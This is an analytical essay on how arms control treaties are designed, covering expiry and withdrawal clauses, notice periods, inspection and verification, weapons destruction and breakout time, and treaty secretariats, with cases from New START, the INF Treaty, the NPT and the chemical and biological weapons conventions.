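In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but his government sent no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Trump called for a better treaty that would last. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China declined to take part. In the weeks after expiry there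 was some chance that both sides would keep to the limits out of caution, but neither had a legal duty to do so or a right to check the other's compliance.

A known expiry date lets each side prepare for the end of a treaty's limits. To comply with New START, the US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening them, with work to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to end. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, add warheads to submarines over many months and expand its land-based force over several years. If the United States and Russia used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation considers that highly unlikely.

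The expiry date was less useful for getting a successor ready. The 1991 START treaty had also expired before its replacement was in force, and for 14 months from December 2009 neither country had treaty inspections of the other's arsenal. In 2026 no replacement was even being negotiated. Article XIV allowed only one extension, so keeping legally binding limits required a new agreement, and a new treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

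If New START had had no expiry date, one side would have had to announce a withdrawal for the limits to end in February 2026. Under the actual clause, they ended without an announcement. An unlimited term would not have prevented Russia from suspending the treaty, and the American complaints about China and shorter-range weapons suggest that the United States might have withdrawn anyway. But it had left a friendly offer unanswered for four months, which does not look like the behavior of a government determined to leave.

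### Free or conditional withdrawal

Most withdrawal clauses let a party leave without giving a reason, and Helfer describes the typical notice as a standard letter of two or three paragraphs. Some treaties bar withdrawal for an initial period or allow it only at set intervals. Arms control treaties usually require a party to explain its withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (ABM Treaty), under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles, is typical. A party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and it had to describe those events in its notice.

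That condition constrains a government very little, because the departing state decides for itself whether the condition is met. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia had no way to contest the reason, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty had lasted thirty years, well beyond the crises of the early Cold War. It ended when the United States, the stronger party, valued missile defence more than Russia's goodwill, much as a realist would predict.

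An exit condition constrains a state more when it depends on outside facts. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires a departing state to explain its reasons fully and give six months' notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, have a similar rule. These rules are meant to stop a government from abandoning its obligations during a conflict, when they matter.

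No party had ever left the landmine convention before 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia and were at peace, gave notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, could not leave until the war ended, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension. The rule against leaving during a war may even have encouraged the other five to leave early, because a government that expects an invasion and thinks it may need mines has to leave while it is still at peace.

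These departures also show that assuming states decide independently whether to withdraw hides the risk that several will leave together. In its first quarter-century the convention looked almost immune to withdrawal, but then one war led five neighbouring states to decide to leave in a single year.

Another drawback of stricter conditions is that a government that wants the forbidden weapon may prefer to cheat if lawful exit is too hard. In Helfer's comparison, a state that withdraws gives notice, stays within the law and exposes itself to scrutiny, whereas a state that violates the treaty secretly does none of this and may never face the consequences if inspection is weak. A strict clause also keeps out half-hearted states, though that may be an advantage in a treaty that is only as effective as its least committed member.

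Exit rules also bind the state that asked for them. Huikuri and Shim found that democracies whose firms invest abroad accept longer commitments when the other country is less democratic. They apparently want to bind an unreliable partner even if it means binding themselves, and keep more freedom when the partner is reliable. Two nuclear rivals face a sharper form of this dilemma, because each wants the other locked in but wants to be free to leave itself. That seems to be why most arms treaties let a state withdraw on short notice, for reasons it judges for itself.

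### Length of notice

The notice periods in secondary sources are not always right, so the table follows the treaty texts.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | Who left, or how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until two years after a notice | Two years | Japan's notice ended it for all parties in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then unlimited by the decision of 1995 | Three months, to the parties and the UN Security Council | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
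| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Unlimited | Six months, or longer if the state is at war | Five states left in 2025–26 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Three months | Nobody withdrew, and it expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | Unlimited | One year, and not in the first three years | The United States left in 2020 and again in 2026 |

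The Vienna Convention's default notice period for withdrawal is twelve months, but more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample depart from it, as Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses*. In Huikuri and Shim's summary, Koremenos and Nau (2010) argue in *Exit, No Exit* that longer notice suits treaties in which one state's early withdrawal would reduce what the remaining states gain. Koremenos and Nau compared notice periods in 86 agreements and found that longer notice tended to go with problems in which each party is tempted to cheat. The arms treaties in the table fit this pattern badly, because the temptation to cheat on them is severe but most require only three or six months' notice. A government that fears for its survival presumably cares more about getting out quickly than about being warned that another party is leaving.

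States seem willing to accept long notice periods for withdrawal, at least in environmental treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign an agreement if it had a relatively long notice period, although few did, or if they had accepted similar withdrawal clauses before. The paper suggests that officials prefer familiar wording, partly because it vindicates their earlier advice. A drafter who wants two years' notice might therefore do well to copy the clause from a treaty the parties already belong to. The study covers only signature, however, and a state that signs may still neglect the treaty or leave it.

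The value of a notice period depends on how the parties use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivals need 24 months from the first warning to prepare a response. Suppose also that the departing state's breakout time is 12 months, meaning that once it decides to stop complying, it needs 12 months of work to gain a usable advantage.

| What the departing state does | How long its rivals are exposed |
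|---|---|
| Gives 3 months' notice and starts work after release | 9 months |
| Gives 12 months' notice and starts work after release | None |
| Gives 12 months' notice and does half the work during it | 6 months |
| Gives 12 months' notice and does all the work during it | 12 months |
| Cheats from the start, and its rivals find out after 6 months | 18 months |

In the fourth row, a year's notice leaves the rivals no safer than no notice. The limits apply until the notice ends, but most arms treaties restrict only what a state may build or deploy, so it can spend the year designing, budgeting and training. Japan was still a party to the Washington treaty when its designers worked on the Yamato, a battleship of nearly twice the tonnage the treaty allowed. The navy laid down the ship in November 1937. The United States broke ground for missile-defence silos in Alaska two days after its release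 from the ABM Treaty. A notice period makes rivals safer only if the treaty also forbids some of this preparation.

### What notice has achieved

A notice period gives the other parties time to bargain, and sometimes they reach a new agreement. Three weeks before the ABM withdrawal took effect, the United States and Russia signed a short treaty on reducing their deployed warheads. After Japan gave notice, a naval conference met in London. Japan walked out, but Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits in March 1936. Neither negotiation kept the departing state in the original treaty. Notice also did not keep the United States in the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and none of the five governments leaving the landmine convention reversed its decision.

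North Korea provides the best example in arms control of how a notice period can help. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993, after inspectors demanded access to two sites they suspected of hiding evidence about its plutonium. The treaty's three-month notice period set a deadline for diplomacy. American and North Korean officials met in New York in June, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. A 1994 agreement froze the country's plutonium reactor, and the freeze held until late 2002. The threat of sanctions and the offer of aid probably did more to bring this about than the notice clause, but the clause gave the two sides time to negotiate.

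The same case exposes a gap in the drafting. Under the Vienna Convention a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, but North Korea had only suspended its own. After the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would be complete the next day, arguing that 89 of the roughly 90 days of notice had already passed in 1993. Other governments disputed this count, and the NPT's parties have never formally settled North Korea's status. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A clause requiring the full notice period to start again after any interruption would have ruled out this argument. Such a clause would not have dealt with the enrichment, for which North Korea had given no notice.

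More recently, two countries reversed their decisions to leave the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty requires a year's notice. South Africa gave notice in October 2016, but a South African court ruled in February 2017 that the government needed parliament's approval to do so, and the government revoked the notice in March. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) examines disputes of this sort between branches of a government. Gambia also revoked its notice, after a change of president, while Burundi, which had given notice at about the same time, left. A notice period can therefore stop a withdrawal if it lasts long enough for someone at home, such as a court or a new president, to overrule the decision.

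Whether a delay on withdrawal protects a country's membership in a treaty can depend on when elections fall. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but its rules kept the country in until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. Biden rejoined, and Huikuri and Shim calculate that the United States was outside for only 107 days. In 2020 Trump also gave six months' notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. That exit took effect on 22 November, about two months before Biden took office, and the United States never rejoined. When Trump returned to power in January 2025, he gave notice under the Paris Agreement within days. The agreement's three-year bar on giving notice had long expired, so the country was out a year later, with three years of his term left.

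The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement lasted only 107 days, but the treaty's exit clause was less successful than that short absence suggests. Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would immediately stop implementing the agreement. The waiting period kept the country formally a party and made it easy to return, but it did not make the government cut emissions. Delaying a country's exit protects restraint only if membership affects its behaviour in the meantime.

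Successes are also harder to count than failures. Helfer's figures for withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 leave out notices that states took back before they took effect, so the best available data omit the cases where notice worked. They also omit threats that never became notices. Good Authority recommends treating exit as a process that runs from threat through announcement and waiting period to departure, and possibly to return. Some governments enter the process mainly to bargain. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, in the 1970s and 1980s to change them, and later rejoined both. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that Germany could in certain circumstances lawfully leave the NPT, and that it could trade this freedom for firmer security guarantees. A withdrawal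 clause gives every party this kind of leverage, and a long notice period makes it safer to use because the government can still change its mind.

### Duties that survive exit

Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before its release, including those during the notice period. Some treaties also keep particular obligations in force after a state leaves. A state that leaves the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it took on as a party. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends.

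The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, one of the longest such periods in any treaty. Italy's withdrawal took effect at the start of 2016, but the British oil company Rockhopper still brought a claim against it under the treaty in 2017. A government gains less by leaving when it must wait two decades to be fully free of its obligations. Companies can also enforce those obligations themselves, by taking the state to arbitration whether or not their own governments want a dispute.

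Unlike investment treaties, arms treaties impose almost no obligations on a state after it leaves. Once the notice period ends, the state may build whatever the treaty prohibited. The standard inspection agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state remains a party, so a country can in principle obtain nuclear equipment as a member in good standing, leave on three months' notice and free the equipment from that agreement's inspections. A drafter could require a departing state to return equipment it received under the treaty, or to admit inspectors for some years after it leaves. But there would be no investors to sue if the state broke such a duty, and a state leaving in order to build a weapon would have strong reason to ignore it. The other parties would have to set their own penalty, or make sure before any exit that the state had little left to build a weapon with.

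## Inspecting compliance and destroying what was given up

Governments judge one another on incomplete evidence, and more harshly once goodwill has gone. A new building at a rival's missile plant may attract little notice in a treaty's first year but look like proof of cheating ten years later. Verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence on whether parties comply, can keep such suspicions from building up. It also makes cheating less attractive, because rivals may discover it before the cheater gains an advantage. Destroying existing weapons makes the forbidden capability slow to rebuild, even after inspections end.

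### From satellites to resident inspectors

Verification usually begins with what each side can observe without the other's help. Arms controllers call the satellites, radars and listening posts used for this "national technical means". They can count silos and submarines and pick up telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. They don't require the other side's consent, so they keep working when relations break down, but a party can hide things from them. Many treaties therefore forbid interference with the other side's satellites. The INF Treaty of 1987, on intermediate-range missiles, did so, and The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* mentions a further measure, opening the roofs of missile shelters so satellites could see inside.

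Each party then declares what it has and where. Inspectors can check these claims, including false ones. If they find a missile at a base declared to have none, they have found a violation, even if they don't know how many missiles the country owns. Routine inspections begin with a full round of visits to check the declarations, followed by a yearly quota of short-notice visits. A quota is useful when relations are bad because a government can use it without accusing anyone. Before the pandemic, New START's parties made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

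Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, so a careful violator would work elsewhere. A challenge inspection lets a party demand access to a suspected site, but making that demand amounts to a public accusation. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors live near a factory's gate and check what comes out, which suits a factory that may lawfully make something close to the banned item.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have also set up commissions where officials raise doubts in private. A government that receives a complaint can explain an odd shipment or correct a mistake before politicians on either side have taken a public position. The commissions can also settle technical questions that the drafters did not foresee.

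Losing inspections can restart competition even if nobody cheats. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen and commanders ask for more weapons. Suppose a rival has 1,500 warheads. Analysts might estimate between 1,450 and 1,550 with inspections, and between 1,300 and 2,000 without them. A cautious planner would prepare for 2,000 even though the rival has changed nothing, and the rival's planners would then react to those preparations.

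There is little statistical evidence that verification makes agreements last. *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* examined 34 comprehensive peace accords signed since the Cold War and found that UN peacekeeping prolonged peace but verification mechanisms did not. Those accords mostly ended civil wars, so the result, like the ceasefire evidence, is of little use for judging agreements on weapons a state can build in secret.

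### What inspectors might learn

States seldom agree to limit arms and inspect one another, even though inspection costs far less than an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that access good enough to reveal cheating often reveals other military secrets too. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

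Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state will keep to a deal if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda W - k$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance that secret work produces the weapon within a given period, $\tau$ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded, $S$ is what the cheater loses if the deal collapses, $W$ is what it gains from having the weapon, and $k$ is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected punishment. The cheater loses the deal if the work succeeds, because the new weapon becomes apparent, or if it fails and the other side notices.

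With invented values of 0.1 for $\lambda$, 10 for $S$, 60 for $W$ and 1 for $k$, the temptation on the right side is 5, and $\tau$ has to be at least 0.44. If satellites alone detect a fifth of violations, no deal will hold. Inspectors could raise that figure to 0.5, which would be enough for a deal to hold. In the model, some level of access would always be enough if inspection revealed nothing else.

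But access also helps the inspecting state fight or out-build the state it inspects. Past some level of openness, it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that limit is 0.6 in the example, any level of detection between 0.44 and 0.6 will satisfy both sides. If the weapon becomes more valuable and $W$ rises to 80, the minimum rises to 0.67 and no level satisfies both. The problem is worst when the items are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors must search more places to find them, and when the inspected state keeps many other secrets in those places.

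Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The sites it was most reluctant to open included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was then helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and it contributed to the 2003 invasion.

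The argument also explains the design of the interwar naval treaties. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the Washington treaty needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its navy chiefs feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop trusting British promises of protection.

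When relations worsen, a government has more to gain from a hidden weapon, so its rivals need inspections that are more likely to detect one. It also has more use for whatever its own inspectors learn, so its rivals can safely allow them less access. An inspection system that both sides accepted when relations were good may therefore become intolerable when they need it most. A drafter who expects relations to cool should choose methods that reveal little beyond whether each side is complying, even if a friendlier government would allow more. Neutral inspectors might help, provided both sides believe that no intelligence service has recruited them.

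One weakness of the theory is that officials may cite security when they have other reasons to resist inspection. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders came to see the same secrets differently in the mid-1980s, when they decided that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was partly from what officials believed, so they can't always tell a real danger from an excuse.

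In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman asks why about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 differ so much in their monitoring. She argues that rivals accept intrusive inspections when political upheaval on one side makes the other less sure of its intentions. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival will cheat does not sign, but one that is 50 percent sure may take the risk if inspectors protect it. The chance to agree on strong inspections could therefore be as brief as the alarm after a crisis, since later events may convince both governments that they were right to be hostile.

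### The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

The INF Treaty came out of such an opening. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile three-warhead missile that could reach most of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there while offering to negotiate. The Soviet Union left the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983 and returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

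The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet officials in its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for letting each side station inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

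The two sides then destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, with each side's inspectors watching the other. Of these, 846 were American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. The two sides also destroyed launchers and support equipment. In a speech reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the American representative on the treaty's commission recalled 115 American inspections in the first 90 days. Over thirteen years the United States carried out 540 inspections and the other parties 311. The quota of short-notice visits fell from 20 a year to 15 and then to 10, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Resident inspectors monitored plants at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

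The ban had no end date, but inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence, though American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the START treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The commission had met 23 times by then, but it held its last regular meeting in 2003 and did not meet again until November 2016, according to Pifer and Meier (2018) in *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*

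Russia grew dissatisfied during that gap. China, India, Pakistan and Iran, none of them bound by the treaty, were acquiring missiles of the kind Russia had given up. In 2005 Russian officials suggested ending the treaty jointly, and the United States refused. In 2007 Vladimir Putin proposed extending the ban worldwide, without success.

By then, according to American intelligence, Russia was probably already developing a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia hid the missile's range. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave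 Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that Russia denied everything, and that only after the United States published the missile's name in late 2017 did Russia admit it existed. Russia then maintained that the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. It also had complaints, chiefly that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

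Evidence from the war in Ukraine makes Russia's denial harder to believe. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a Ukrainian official who counted 23 launches of the 9M729 between August and October 2025, and a military source who said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres, which would be two and a half times the distance Russia had acknowledged in testing. Reuters also saw pictures of debris marked 9M729 from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Russia could have changed the missile after 2019, so the debris does not prove how far it could fly while the treaty was in force.

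### Whether longer inspection would have saved the treaty

Press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service say that the United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, with no inspectors on the ground, but took five years to confront Russia. Detection therefore does not seem to have been the main difficulty. The United States may have spent some of that time confirming the violation and protecting the sources that revealed it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, detecting violations earlier would help little.

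The old inspections, if extended unchanged, might also have missed the 9M729. The short-notice visits covered sites that the parties had declared in the 1980s, and Votkinsk built ballistic missiles, whereas the 9M729 is a cruise missile from a different design bureau. An inspector also cannot tell a missile's range by looking at it. Pifer and Meier hoped in 2018 that Russia could settle the matter by exhibiting the missile to American experts. In January 2019, Russia offered a similar exhibition and a demonstration of the missile's range, but the United States replied that an inspection could not confirm the range and that Russia had to destroy the missile.

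Rules written for this problem would have helped more than extending the old ones. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) points out that proving the fixed and mobile launchers had fired the same missile would presumably take advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry. A treaty could require the parties to share telemetry from such tests, or forbid testing a missile from a fixed launcher if it also has a mobile ground launcher. Russia would have had to agree to these rules in the 1980s, when fear of the other side's missiles was still fresh, because by 2005 it wanted to leave the treaty.

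Russia's wish to leave is the strongest reason to doubt that inspectors would have saved the treaty, since inspection does not change what a state wants. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, blame the treaty's end on its rigidity after other countries had acquired the missiles it banned. With inspectors in place, Russia might have decided around 2007 to withdraw openly, and the treaty would have formally ended a decade sooner. But Russia's neighbours would have had that decade to respond, and Russia would have lost the advantage of building the missile while the United States stayed bound.

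Regular commission meetings would have had a better chance of helping. Pifer and Meier thought the complaint about Romania was manageable, for instance by letting Russian visitors look inside a few launch tubes of their choice among the site's 24. By the time the commission met again in 2016, Russia had finished testing its missile and was about to deploy it. If inspections had continued for longer, they would therefore most likely have exposed the breach earlier, and there is a small chance that early talks would have dealt with the grievances behind it.

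### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had inspectors. It gave its parties nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful use, and nobody checked whether they did. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

After signing the convention, the Soviet Union remained a party while expanding its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and other governments had no right to send inspectors. A defector described the programme to Britain in 1989, and President Boris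 Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

From 1995 the parties negotiated an inspection protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheaters and would still endanger defence and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe here because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. Inspectors must look closely to tell them apart, and close inspection exposes valuable secrets. The obstacles that kept inspections out of the convention would also have hampered inspectors, so their absence doesn't fully explain the convention's failure. Still, even a weak right to visit Sverdlovsk would have made the story about the meat much harder to sustain.

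The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Its inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents declared by eight countries. The treaty required possessors to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous stocks within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, so no possessor had to disarm far ahead of the others. The largest possessors, Russia and the United States, missed the final deadline, finishing in September 2017 and July 2023 respectively. Both continued destroying their stocks for years after Cold War fears had faded, and inspectors let each government see that the other was doing the same.

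Inspectors can verify the destruction of only those weapons they know about. In March 2018, six months after Russia had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Syria is the worse failure. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships removed by June 2014. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syrian forces kept using chlorine and used sarin in April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the inspectorate blamed the government for the 2017 attack, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights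 in 2021. Inspection had removed most of a large arsenal and produced a credible record of the cheating, but nobody with the power to stop the cheating was willing to.

The convention does allow a party to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, with as little as twelve hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can block it, though the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment. No party is known to have used this right, although governments have often accused one another of violations. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, may reveal how it got its information, and can expect a challenge in return. The first use will also seem more hostile the longer the right goes unused. The INF Treaty's quota visits avoided this problem because they didn't require an accusation.

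At the start of 2026, the chemical convention had 193 parties, and all declared stocks had been destroyed. Inspectors had gained better access in Syria after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and they believed that more than 100 further sites there might have been part of the old chemical weapons programme. The biological convention had nearly as many parties but no inspectors. A working group set up in 2022 had not produced an inspection system, and Trump's September 2025 proposal to the UN for AI-assisted verification had not been implemented. That convention's next review conference is due by 2027.

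The chemical convention has the better record, partly because of inspection, though the two treaties also differ in other ways. Its clearest success is the destruction of the declared stocks, which nobody can undo by expelling inspectors.

### Destruction and breakout time

Destruction lengthens breakout time, which gives rivals longer to respond before a cheater gains an advantage. If $r$ is the time the rivals need to respond, $d$ the delay before they notice and $b$ the breakout time, the period in which they are exposed is

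$$E = r + d - b$$

or zero if the result is negative. In the earlier example of a state that cheats from the start, these were 24, 6 and 12 months, which gave 18 months of exposure. Perfect inspection would cut $d$ to zero and still leave 12 months of exposure. Destroying enough equipment to raise $b$ to 30 months would leave none, even with the same slow detection.

Destruction also restrains a party for longer than inspection does. Inspection stops on the day a party expels the inspectors, and $d$ may grow at once. But to cheat, the party still has to replace what it destroyed, which takes money, sites and workers, and creates activity that satellites could detect. Its leaders must also win a new argument at home for spending on the weapon. A treaty gains much less when a party disables something but keeps it. For example, Congress has already provided money to reopen the launch tubes that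 the US Navy disabled.

Neither the SS-20 nor its American counterparts returned after the INF Treaty ended, but the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. It could do so because it had kept similar missiles on its ships, and the test used a naval launcher. It did not deploy a launcher of this kind abroad until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines. The treaty had eliminated the finished missiles but permitted technology that made a prototype quick to build. It had also let each side keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems from the missiles it destroyed. Drafters who want a longer breakout time have to cover production lines, components and close substitutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this in part by requiring parties to destroy their weapons plants or convert them to peaceful use.

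The knowledge needed to rebuild weapons survives even their thorough destruction. Iraq gave up its weapons but kept the scientists who could have restarted the programmes, and Saddam intended to resume them once sanctions ended. Biological arsenals are even harder to eliminate by destroying stockpiles, because a laboratory can grow a new arsenal from a few surviving cultures. Destruction delays rearmament longest where the banned capability depends on large, expensive equipment that takes years to replace, and the delay shrinks as technology makes replacement faster.

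## Setting up a body that outlives the crisis

Someone has to run inspections and destruction schedules after ministers have turned to other matters. Many treaties therefore have a secretariat, a permanent staff that serves the treaty between meetings of its parties. Its most basic job is to call those meetings. When a meeting is scheduled, each government has to put someone in charge of the subject and decide what to say about it. The INF Treaty's commission met only when a party requested it, so it was able to go thirteen years without meeting.

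Secretariat staff also keep the records. Diplomats usually change posts every few years, so an official who has worked on a treaty for fifteen years may be the only person who knows why the parties worded a limit as they did. The staff collect and publish national reports, which gives journalists and opposition politicians figures to quote when a government falls behind. They often write the first draft of a proposal, so the parties don't have to argue about whose text to start from.

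A treaty body's staff also defend its budget. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, describe how the UN agency for Palestinian refugees responded when the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding it. The agency's staff campaigned for other governments to pay more, and it kept operating. Staff have salaries and pensions at stake, and this self-interest can help a treaty by keeping somebody working on the danger in quiet years. But their interest in the organisation's survival can also conflict with restraint, because officials who depend on a large member's dues may hesitate to accuse it of cheating.

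### Staff, money and mandate

Parties can set up their own secretariat or borrow one. The NPT has none of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is eleven years older than the treaty, carries out the inspections, and UN officials organise the review conferences. The landmine convention's small support unit works from a demining centre in Geneva. Borrowing is quick and cheap, and a host with other work will probably survive a loss of interest in any one treaty. But the host's managers set the priorities, and they may move staff to whatever worries governments now.

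The size of a treaty body's staff limits what it can do. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four people inside the UN's disarmament office, which is enough to organise meetings and chase late reports but not to investigate a suspicious outbreak. The chemical weapons inspectorate employs roughly 500.

The body's money can come from assessed contributions, which each member owes under a formula, or from voluntary ones, which each government decides on each time. Voluntary money arrives fastest just after a crisis and is likely to shrink as fear fades. Donors can also reserve it for projects they like. Assessed contributions continue unless a government chooses to break an obligation, so they offer some protection when governments lose interest, but much less when a government turns hostile, because it can stop paying or leave.

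The World Health Organization, also created by treaty, shows how much damage aAdonor's departure can do. It gets most of its money from voluntary contributions, and the United States, its largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave. That May the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. They also agreed to raise assessed dues by 20 percent. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention and the panel that assesses climate science for governments.

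Spreading dues across members limits how much one departure can hurt the budget. The UN caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22 percent, and many treaty bodies use a similar scale. If a member paying that much leaves, the others would each have to pay 28 percent more to make up the loss, which is unpleasant but possible. If the departing member had paid half the budget, the others would have to double their payments.

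Organisations seem to cope better with losing one powerful member than with losing many ordinary ones. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die the larger the share of its members that leave. But withdrawal by a region's dominant state is associated with survival, and many such states return, often after reforms. Powerful states may leave to change organisations they expect to use again, so this pattern doesn't mean that losing a major payer is harmless.

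The parties also have to decide how political the staff's work should be. A technical body measures and publishes, while a political one may also judge who has broken the rules and recommend a response. Governments have less reason to attack a body that only reports measurements, but they can ignore it more easily. Treaties often divide the work. The ozone treaty, for example, leaves the science to expert panels and decisions about compliance to the parties.

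### How organisations end

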